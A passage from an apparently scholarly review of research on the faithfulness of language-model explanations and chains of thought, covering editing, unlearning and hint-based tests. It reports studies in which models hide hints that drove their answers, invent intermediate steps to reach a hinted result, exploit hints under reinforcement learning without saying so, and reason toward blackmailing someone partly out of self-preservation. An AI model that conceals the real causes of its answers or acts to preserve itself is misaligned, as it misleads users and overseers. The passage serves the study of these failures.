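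Hase and colleagues trained a T5 model as the observer to predict the outputs of the model under test. The table compares human explanations with those of four T5 systems on SNLI and CommonsenseQA. It lists the observer's accuracy in per cent and LAS in percentage points.

| Source of the explanations | SNLI, accuracy | SNLI, LAS | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | CommonsenseQA, LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
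| People | 98.4 | 4.3 | 90.1 | 14.7 |
| Joint model, explains without using its label | 93.7 | −15.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 |
| Joint model, explains its predicted label | 100.0 | 4.3 | 92.3 | −1.3 |
| Separate explainer, one explanation per question | 93.9 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 3.8 |
| Separate explainer, one explanation per possible answer | 99.8 | 6.7 | 88.5 | 10.3 |

On CommonsenseQA, the joint model that explains its predicted label beats people on accuracy but has a LAS near zero, so its apparent advantage depended on explanations that leak the label. The SNLI scores are less certain because about 97% of the human explanations leak the label, which leaves the other 3% to determine half of the score. The margin of error for the best system is 4.5 points.

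The three lead researchers also acted as observers for 600 examples. Their gains had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with T5's, so the automatic score is a rough guide to what helps a person. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations depended most on whether the explanation revealed the answer, which is another reason to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness.

A low LAS shows that the explanations don't generally help this observer predict the model. It doesn't quite show that they are unfaithful, since a true account of a strange process might confuse T5. A high score doesn't prove faithfulness either. If a classifier responds to the number 15, and that number happens to occur in reviews that complain of boredom, the explanation "the writer was bored" will help an observer predict the labels even though it isn't why the classifier chose them.

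In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) pointed out that such scores rely on the assumption that the observer reasons much like the model. The model can't be its own observer, because it would predict its own output perfectly without any explanation. They also found that an observer's knowledge from earlier training makes it hard to isolate what the explanation contributed.

### Noise and shared input words

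Wiegreffe and colleagues set a weaker requirement. If a joint model's explanation is related to its label, the two should at least depend on the input in similar ways. They tested this on T5 models trained on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

In the first test, they added random noise to the vectors of the input words and gradually increased its variance. If the label changed while the explanation stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected. For the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun" with a suitable explanation up to a variance of 15. At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the three-choice questions, accuracy also fell most between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. The other two datasets gave similar results.

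The second test used gradients to rank the input words by their importance for the label and, separately, for the explanation. The researchers then masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of the words and retrained the model, as in ROAR. On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than masking random words did, and masking the words that mattered for the label worsened the explanations more than random masking did.

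Both results are weaker than they look. Enough noise disrupts the whole network, so the label and the explanation would probably fail together even if unrelated parts of the network produced them. Retraining shows which words in the data are useful, and an informative word such as "friends" is useful both for predicting the label and for explaining it. The researchers also measured an explanation's quality by how much it helped another model find the correct answer, rather than the tested model's own answer. This measure uses the gold labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude.

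Wiegreffe and colleagues described the properties they tested as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, one network could predict labels while a separate network, trained on human explanations of the same data, writes a sentence about each input. The second network has no access to the first, so its sentences cannot be based on how the first reached a label. Yet if both have learned the task well, they could fail at similar noise levels and depend on the same words. The sentences could also help an observer and never contradict one another. The pair could therefore pass every test in this section, even though its explanations would be faithful only by luck.

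### From trained explanations to prompts

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists 65 datasets of human explanations, including highlights, free text and more structured forms. Collecting a dataset for every new task was expensive, so *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) tried models that learn to explain from a few examples. People found at most 51% of the models' explanations plausible, even with OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, compared with 76% of human explanations.

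In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used worked examples instead of training. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, the text given to a language model, and wrote out the steps before each answer. One test problem concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples contained only answers, the model answered 27. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the method more than doubled the success rate of the largest models. It did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

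Wei and colleagues chose the name "chain of thought" partly because explanations in earlier work usually came after the answer. The order matters because written reasoning can affect an answer only if it comes first. When they moved the reasoning after the answer in their examples, performance was about the same as with no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots didn't help either, so the improvement from chain of thought required more than extra text before the answer.

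*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) tested prompts with explanations placed before or after the answer and found only small to moderate gains for three of the four language models.

Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that it only suggests how the model might have reached its answer. In their comparisons, writing the steps first improved accuracy on average, but a particular answer may not have come from the steps above it, since the model still had the question in its prompt and could have answered from that directly. Researchers later edited the steps to test whether the answer depended on them.

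## Editing a chain of thought to test whether the answer depends on it, 2023–2026

The simplest of these edits changes one number. In the cafeteria problem, one could replace "23 − 20 = 3" with "23 − 20 = 5" and let the model continue. If its answer depends on that step, it should then add 5 and 6 and answer 11. *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought* (Gao, 2023) tried this with GPT-4 on GSM8K problems. For each chain of thought that had led to a correct answer, Gao changed a random number by up to 3, deleted everything after it and had the model write the rest again. In 68% of cases, the error did not carry through to the answer. On problems that GPT-4 got wrong when it had to answer immediately, it still reached the right answer after 65% of the edits, so it must often have corrected the number while continuing.

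Gao cited Jain and Wallace's criticism of attention maps as a reason to look for better ways to trace information through language models. A chain of thought resembles an attention map because the model produces it while answering, and readers may take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. It also resembles the rationale in a select-then-predict model, because the model receives it as input before predicting the answer.

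A chain of thought only partly resembles a rationale, because a language model can also answer directly from the question. Deleting "waste of time" from a review removes evidence that the classifier may have no other way to get, whereas a language model can work out "23 − 20 = 3" again if that step is deleted. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step originally, or it may have used the step and then recomputed it after the deletion.

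### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrases and dots

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the first systematic set of such tests. They used a dialogue assistant with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and sampled 100 chains per question, with an average length of four sentences. One question says that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers altered such chains in four ways:

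- Early answering cuts the chain off after a given sentence and asks for the answer.
- Adding mistakes replaces one sentence with a wrong version and lets the model continue. When the sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and chose 4.67%.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the chain and lets the model continue.
- Filler tokens replace the whole chain with a row of dots.

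For early answering and adding mistakes, they measured how often an edit at each point in the chain changed the answer. They summarised the results as an area over the curve, which is roughly the average share of changed answers, so 0 would mean that the edits never changed the answer. The table gives these values for six of the benchmarks, with the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
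|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on OpenBookQA and ARC Easy. These differences have little to do with how much the chain improves accuracy, since LogiQA gained only a point and had the second-highest values. They follow the accuracy without a chain much more closely, partly because two sets of mostly correct answers must largely agree. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain, so removing the chain could change at most about 8% of the answers, regardless of how the model used it.

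Adding mistakes gave higher values than early answering on every benchmark, probably because a mistake pushes the model towards a different answer. Chance may also contribute, because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake and might sometimes have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

Paraphrasing the chain hardly affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots did not raise accuracy above the level without a chain. Lanham and colleagues took this as evidence that neither hidden signals in the wording nor extra computation explains the chain's benefit. On some benchmarks, long rows of dots lowered accuracy slightly. They suggested that such input may lie outside the model's training distribution, the usual objection to deletion tests.

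Lanham and colleagues took their definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg, but their review of related work covers only chains of thought and other prompting methods. Their tests nevertheless resemble older ones. Replacing the chain with dots is a comprehensiveness test with the chain as the rationale. Paraphrasing the chain tests for the kind of code that a select-then-predict model can hide in its choice of punctuation, since rewording would destroy the code but keep the reasons. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) made part of this connection in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which discusses comprehensiveness, sufficiency and ROAR alongside the tests for chains of thought.

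Later scores are closer still to the older ones. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures the change in the answer's probability instead of counting changed answers. *LIFT* (2025) scores a step by

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where q is the question, a the answer, r the chain and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the chain after someone has replaced step i. A comparison of the formulas shows that this is the numerator of Li and colleagues' 2016 score for an erased word, with a reasoning step in place of the word.

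### Model size and accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often the chain changed the answer in models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, the chain changed the answer less often in larger models and on easier sums. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

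Bentham and colleagues found similar trends in two families of open models, but at different model sizes. The chain's influence began to fall at about one billion parameters in one family and below seven billion in the other. They also suspected that the score measures more than faithfulness, since a weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without a chain. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter after the options were shuffled. The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), which made them doubt that it measures faithfulness.

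The correction creates part of this correlation. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and neither ever changes its answer because of a chain. One model always picks A, even after the options are reordered, so its score is 1/1 = 1. The other is always right, so it picks the same letter only when the right option keeps its place, about a quarter of the time, and its score is 1/0.25 = 4. Without the correction, R² was only 0.025. The doubt is still reasonable because, as the ARC Easy numbers show, a chain can change few answers when the model can do without it.

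Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, but researchers still use their tests. *CASE* (2026), for example, scores chains of thought with the early-answering and filler-token tests.

### Removing a step from the model's parameters

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners* that models surprisingly often give correct answers after incorrect chains and incorrect answers after correct ones. A model evidently has other ways of reaching an answer, and editing the chain doesn't remove them. If someone deletes "whales are mammals" from a chain, the model still stores that fact in its parameters.

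Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore removed the content of a step from the parameters. They distinguish contextual faithfulness, which concerns the effect of the written text on the answer, from parametric faithfulness, which concerns whether the written reasoning matches the reasoning inside the model. Their method, FUR, works as follows:

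1. The model writes a chain, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. Further training makes the model less likely to produce the content words of one sentence. It changes only a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts.
3. The researchers check that the altered model still gives the same answers to other questions.
4. The altered model answers the original question without writing a chain.

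A chain counts as faithful if removing any one sentence changes the answer. A finer score measures how much the probability of the original answer falls. It works like comprehensiveness, except that the model is altered instead of the text.

Tutek and colleagues tested four open models with up to eight billion parameters, using only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of chains for which the answer changed under FUR and under Lanham and colleagues' test of adding mistakes, on two of the four datasets.

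| Model | OpenBookQA, FUR | OpenBookQA, mistakes | StrategyQA, FUR | StrategyQA, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.3 | 18.0 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.6 | 45.9 | 71.0 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 35.7 | 48.2 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3 mini | 46.2 | 38.5 | 22.2 | 49.7 |

Across all the datasets, FUR gave the higher figure in 12 of 16 comparisons, and Tutek and colleagues concluded that edits to the text may underestimate faithfulness. They consider FUR's figures a lower bound too, because an unchanged answer could mean that the chain was unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had another valid line of reasoning.

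Some of the changed answers may be accidents, though. Unlearning a step also changed between 0.5% and 5.2% of the answers to other questions, depending on the model and dataset. Chains had about five steps on average. If each step has a 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 14% of chains will count as faithful for no good reason. (The true rate is probably lower, because some of the other questions depended on the same facts.)

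FUR also measures something different from Lanham and colleagues' tests. The altered model never receives the chain, so a changed answer shows that the answer depends on the knowledge in a step, but not that it depends on the written step. As with ROAR, the model tested is not the one that produced the explanation.

People often would not choose the steps that mattered most. Their ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the fall in probability.

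### Edits that the model corrects

Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering, and these models often correct mistakes in their own text. Editing a chain can trigger this correction and so change the behaviour the edit was meant to measure. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, add two three-digit numbers.

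Kang and colleagues prepared 256 chains of thought that solve addition problems in steps. For 111 + 435, the chain adds 400, 30 and 5 in turn and gets 511, 541 and 546. The researchers changed a digit in one step and recorded the next number the model wrote. If 511 becomes 611 in the second addition, the model should write 641. On average, it wrote the number that follows from the edit in only 39.3% of cases. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original answer otherwise.

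They then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the results by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them. In 10.0% it added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer, and in 13.3% it gave the right answer without acknowledging the error. It carried the error through to the answer in only 3.3%. A test based only on the final answer would count nearly all of these chains as unfaithful, even though a model that relied on its chain might well correct a visible mistake. A commenter on Gao's post had similarly suggested that a model may treat a wrong number as a typo and continue with the number it expected.

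Kang and colleagues tested whether the model relies on a step when nobody has edited it. They recorded attention weights from unedited runs on other sums and imposed them on the edited runs. In the second addition, the model then wrote the number implied by the edit in 73.3% of cases, compared with 21.1% when it computed its own weights. Imposing weights from other edited runs gave 14.7%, so fixing the weights did not by itself cause the increase. The model apparently relies on this step when it is unedited and shifts its attention elsewhere when the step contains an error. Most other steps showed a weaker pattern or none, so the result doesn't extend to the whole chain.

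Editing a chain's text can also make the chain look more influential than replacing the model's internal vectors does. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B a list of facts about invented words, each in the form "The r of X is Y", and questions that required two to six lookups. They altered steps either by editing the text or by replacing the model's internal vectors for a step with vectors from a run in which that step had a different result. Each alteration implied a specific new answer. Editing the text produced that answer in 88.2% of cases, and replacing the vectors produced it in 76.9%. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 67.6% and 54.8%.

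Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness. But they replaced the vectors at only one layer at a time, so the rest of the computation could still use the original word from the layers below. This may partly explain the lower figure. The difference from Kang and colleagues' results may also come from the tasks, because a model can probably recognise a wrong sum more easily than a wrong invented word.

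Training a model to do better on one test should improve its results on all of them if the tests measure a single property. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to improve one score at a time. Among Lanham and colleagues' four tests, training for one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the first dataset and 51 of 72 on the second. Training for the unlearning score more reliably improved the scores computed without changing the model's parameters, doing so in 47 of 55 cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues concluded that tests based on editing text measure related but distinct properties. Similarly, the best explanation had varied with which of Chan and colleagues' deletion scores for heatmaps was used.

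### Sentences the model would not have written

An edited chain, like a review with missing words, may be an out-of-distribution input. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in scenarios where a model may threaten to expose someone's private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the model's reasoning, some written by hand and others taken from different chains. They also sampled many continuations from the model and kept those with the intended meaning, to get sentences it would plausibly write at that point.

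The handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had almost no effect on the final decision. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the threats entirely. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the surrounding text, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer doesn't depend on its chain of thought. However, the model's own sentences may have been more specific to the situation. Macar and colleagues matched meanings by the similarity of sentence vectors, which could easily miss such a difference.

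*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which cites Edin and colleagues' work on deletion scores, alters steps to break a chain's logic while keeping its language coherent. Avoiding odd wording may not be enough, because Kang and colleagues' altered sums were also well formed, and the model still detected the errors.

### Redundant steps

The answer may also stay the same after an edit because the chain repeats the edited information. Leave-one-out had the same problem with repetitive reviews, and Gao described it in chains. If a model reads a value from three places and uses the most common one, changing one of them hardly affects the output, although all three contribute. Gao therefore used Shapley values, which average the effect of blanking out a number over all combinations of the other numbers, so each of the three places gets a third of the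 credit. Zhao, Sun and colleagues also argue that disturbing a single step is not enough to determine whether it is faithful.

Unlike text deleted from a review, content deleted from a chain of thought may reappear because the model can write it again. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to remove a statement before it stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four removals, and their absence had almost no effect on the model's decision to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect, but this difference appeared only when the researchers compared chains from which the content was completely absent. When they removed a sentence once and let the model continue, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

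Even removing the whole chain of thought doesn't show what the model uses instead. The forum post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes a more direct approach, which alters the answer the model computes internally before it writes the chain. If the final answer also changes, the early answer influenced it.

### Dependence and completeness

An answer can depend heavily on a chain of thought that leaves out an important cause of that answer. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues studied tasks on which people disagree about the right label. They separated the effect of the reasoning text from that of the model's prior tendencies and attributed 99% of the variance in final accuracy to the text. This result doesn't show what caused the model to write that text.

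Suppose a model screening job applications writes that a candidate is overqualified and then rejects her. If deleting this sentence reverses the decision, the decision depends on the chain of thought. But the candidate's name may have made the model more likely to write the sentence. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same résumés under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified were among those that most strongly encouraged rejection, and the name affected which sentences the model wrote. Editing the chain cannot expose this influence, because the name has its effect before the sentence is written. Similarly, in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the word "Iran" determined which word the selector passed on.

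Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish incomplete chains, which omit a cause, from unfaithful ones. They applied the filler-token and unlearning tests to chains that hint tests had classified as unfaithful for leaving out a cue in the prompt. For some models, more than half of these chains counted as faithful on another test. The results are compatible because a chain can influence an answer without naming everything that influenced the chain. But an incomplete chain can still leave out a cause that matters to the reader. A rejected job candidate, for example, could read that she was overqualified and learn nothing about the effect of her name.

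Some newer tests require more than a changed answer. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning for a different conclusion and checks that the model's reasoning or answer changes. The reasoning and answer must also be consistent with each other before and after the insertion. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule computes the decision from an intermediate result, such as adding up a student's scores on a marking rubric. Each edit to the scores therefore has one correct effect on the decision, much as a planted shortcut gives a heatmap test a known answer. A model that passes has used the scores in its decision, but it may still have based the scores on something the rubric doesn't mention, such as the student's handwriting or name.

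## Hints in the prompt and the dispute over chain of thought, 2023–2026

Researchers have to change an applicant's name and run the model again to find out whether the name affects its decision. In the hint test, they similarly ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue very probably caused the switch, and they can check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the cue.

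Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. Biasing cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the cue.

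In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two early reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that in the same study, chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Young also notes the study's finding that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

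### Twelve open models in 2026

Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and again with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. The five hints that added text to the prompt led models to switch to the wrong answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model had treated the hint as a reason in its chain of thought.

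By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and barely correlated with model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests that the provider may have updated the model, the judge may have used a broader standard, and the new hints were more explicit. The wording of the hints alone could explain much of the difference. One hint said the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key and included an instruction to use it, and a model that follows an instruction is likely to mention it.

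In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied a second classifier to the same cases. The classifier searched each chain for phrases such as "the professor suggested", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three language models. The table gives the percentage of switches in which each classifier found an acknowledgment.

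| Hint | Switches | Phrase search and panel | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

On the professor hint, the classifiers disagreed in 885 cases, and in 883 of these only the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgment. Most of these chains mention the professor, but Claude did not classify the answer as resting on the professor's opinion. The ranking of models also depends on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude as judge, at 68.3%. A mention is enough to warn a reader that the prompt contained a hint, but a reader who wants to know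 why the model chose its answer needs Claude's stricter standard.

Some of the switches may also be accidents. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so the data don't show how often a model moves to a given wrong answer by chance. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, gives a rough estimate of 3.1% (186 switches in 5,976 runs). The true rate may be lower, because the top position could itself attract some answers. With the hint about an earlier answer, models switched in 10.9% of runs. If the accident rate is close to 3.1%, more than a quarter of those switches had nothing to do with the hint, and a faithful chain would not have cited it. The earlier-answer hint also had the lowest rate of acknowledgment under the stricter standard, so that rate may make the models look less faithful than they are.

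A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the final answers may omit the hint because they omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not adequately explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it by other means. In their view, a faithful chain correctly describes the causally important parts of the model's computation. They divide this requirement into four conditions. Their example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm can illustrate these conditions. A model typically works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

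- Causal relevance: every step must matter to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer must depend on the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies this sum without mentioning the hint. The other steps are then not the real basis for its answer.
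- Completeness: the chain must include all critical causes of the answer, though not every internal operation.
- Soundness: the reasoning must meet the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

Edits to the chain of thought test relevance and dependence, while hint tests mainly test completeness. Soundness, which Barez and colleagues also list, should not be a condition for faithfulness. If a model miscalculates 25 + 144 as 159 and writes 159, its chain is unsound but accurately reports its reasoning. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but they then call the four conditions jointly necessary.

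The most persuasive evidence in the paper comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced a model's internal computation on a trigonometry problem. The prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 so that its calculation would end at 4. Another of their examples is less relevant because it concerns an explanation given after the answer, not the reasoning used to reach it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by something like a table lookup, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

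Barez and colleagues also cite cases without a planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found that models sometimes made illogical leaps in maths problems without acknowledging them. The researchers had each model grade its own reasoning to test whether it could recognise these leaps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 questions with a confirmed leap, which the researchers took as a sign that it was aware of its errors. But it also did so in 40 of the other 56 questions, so this is weak evidence of awareness.

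To estimate how many researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers dated between April 2024 and June 2025 with a term such as "chain-of-thought" in the abstract, and used GPT-4o to classify excerpts. In 217 papers, a central claim depended on the chain reflecting the model's computation. The claim concerned the paper's method in 186 of these, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading its reasoning, and safety in the other 31. Such claims were more common in papers on medical AI (14 of 35) and autonomous robots (14 of 37).

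These figures depend on how the papers are classified. An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 such papers, including 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. By either count, the assumption is common, much as the claim that attention explains predictions was common by 2016. The counts don't measure how often the chains in these papers were unfaithful.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

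Zaman and Srivastava agree that models often leave out hints. They tested three small models on three datasets with three kinds of hint, and at least 80% of the chains failed the hint test in every combination. But they deny that this makes the chains unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components, and a chain of thought has to compress it into a short sequence of sentences. The chain will be incomplete, but what it includes may still be accurate.

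Their first argument is that the failing chains often pass the filler-token and unlearning tests. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases for many of the combinations, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one hint. At least half of the chains they could test from that model passed the unlearning test. They later repeated the filler-token test on two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. Up to 72% of the failing chains passed when black squares marked the hinted option. When the hint was in the metadata, almost none passed, except for Qwen's on one dataset.

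A chain can pass the test with dots by affecting the answer, even if it doesn't describe the reasons for that answer. In the trigonometry problem, the invented value of 0.8 may well have helped the model arrive at 4, so that chain could pass despite concealing where the 4 came from. The unlearning test is limited to cases where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, which here means that the hint was enough to produce the wrong answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

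### Sampling until the model mentions the hint

If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, Zaman and Srivastava reason, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. They therefore sampled 128 chains for each question and kept the n chains that ended in the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is

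faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. They averaged this over the questions. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, the curves for the small models hardly rose.

A faithful@16 score near 0.9 can be misleading, because it is possible even when few chains mention the hint. If 40 chains end in the hinted answer and only 4 of them mention the hint, faithful@16 is 0.88 but faithful@1 is 0.10. A user who reads one chain would miss the hint nine times out of ten.

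Zaman and Srivastava considered the objection that their measure picks out the rare faithful chains. They replied that a steady rise with k fits incomplete reports but not faithfulness that occurs at random. But under their formula, the score rises with k whenever any chain mentions the hint, whatever the reason. They also argued that random mentions would produce similar growth for all three hints. But a model that mentions one hint at random in 10% of its chains and another in 0.2% would score about 0.8 or 0.9 on the first at k = 16 and only 0.03 on the second.

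The experiment also doesn't support their suggestion that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, since drawing more chains doesn't make any of them longer. Other results also count against it. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that chains that didn't mention the hint were longer, and Young found no consistent relation between length and acknowledgment. In Young's study, GPT-OSS-120B had one of the shortest median chains, at 951 tokens, and the second-highest acknowledgment rate, at 84.9%.

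Their judge was also inaccurate. Measured against the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. The researchers repeated the two comparison tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. For faithful@k, however, a false mention becomes more likely as more chains are checked. If a judge wrongly finds a mention in 5% of chains, the chance of at least one false mention among 16 is 56%.

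### The hint's effect through the chain

The strongest part of the reply measures how a hint reaches the answer. A hint can act directly, because the model still has the prompt when it answers, or indirectly, by changing the chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava separated the two by combining prompts and chains from different runs. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c and cₕ the chains the model wrote for each, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

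direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the chain of thought the model wrote after seeing it, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only that chain. The hint's direct effect is 0.20 and its indirect effect is 0.35, so the hint influences p more through the chain than directly.

For chains that did not mention the professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was mostly larger than the indirect effect for hints in the metadata, but mostly smaller for black squares. In Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the chains made the hinted answer less likely.

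This is good evidence that the small models' chains of thought helped produce their answers. They still aren't good explanations, because a reader won't learn about the professor from them, just as the rejected job candidate learns nothing about the effect of her name. A careful reader could perhaps notice something wrong, depending on how the hint changes the reasoning. Macar and colleagues distinguish hints that produce plainly illogical steps, which the model would reject without the hint, from hints that slightly bias many steps. In the second case, each sentence may look fine on its own.

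### How much an explanation can leave out

The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that because nobody knows how a language model actually reaches its conclusions, researchers test something easier, which is whether the answer depends on anything besides the chain of thought. It nearly always will, since any difficult decision has a huge number of causes, and people who explain their decisions don't list them all either. The post adds that reasoning too long for a single pass through the network has to go through the written text, which makes the text unusually informative compared with other ways of studying a model.

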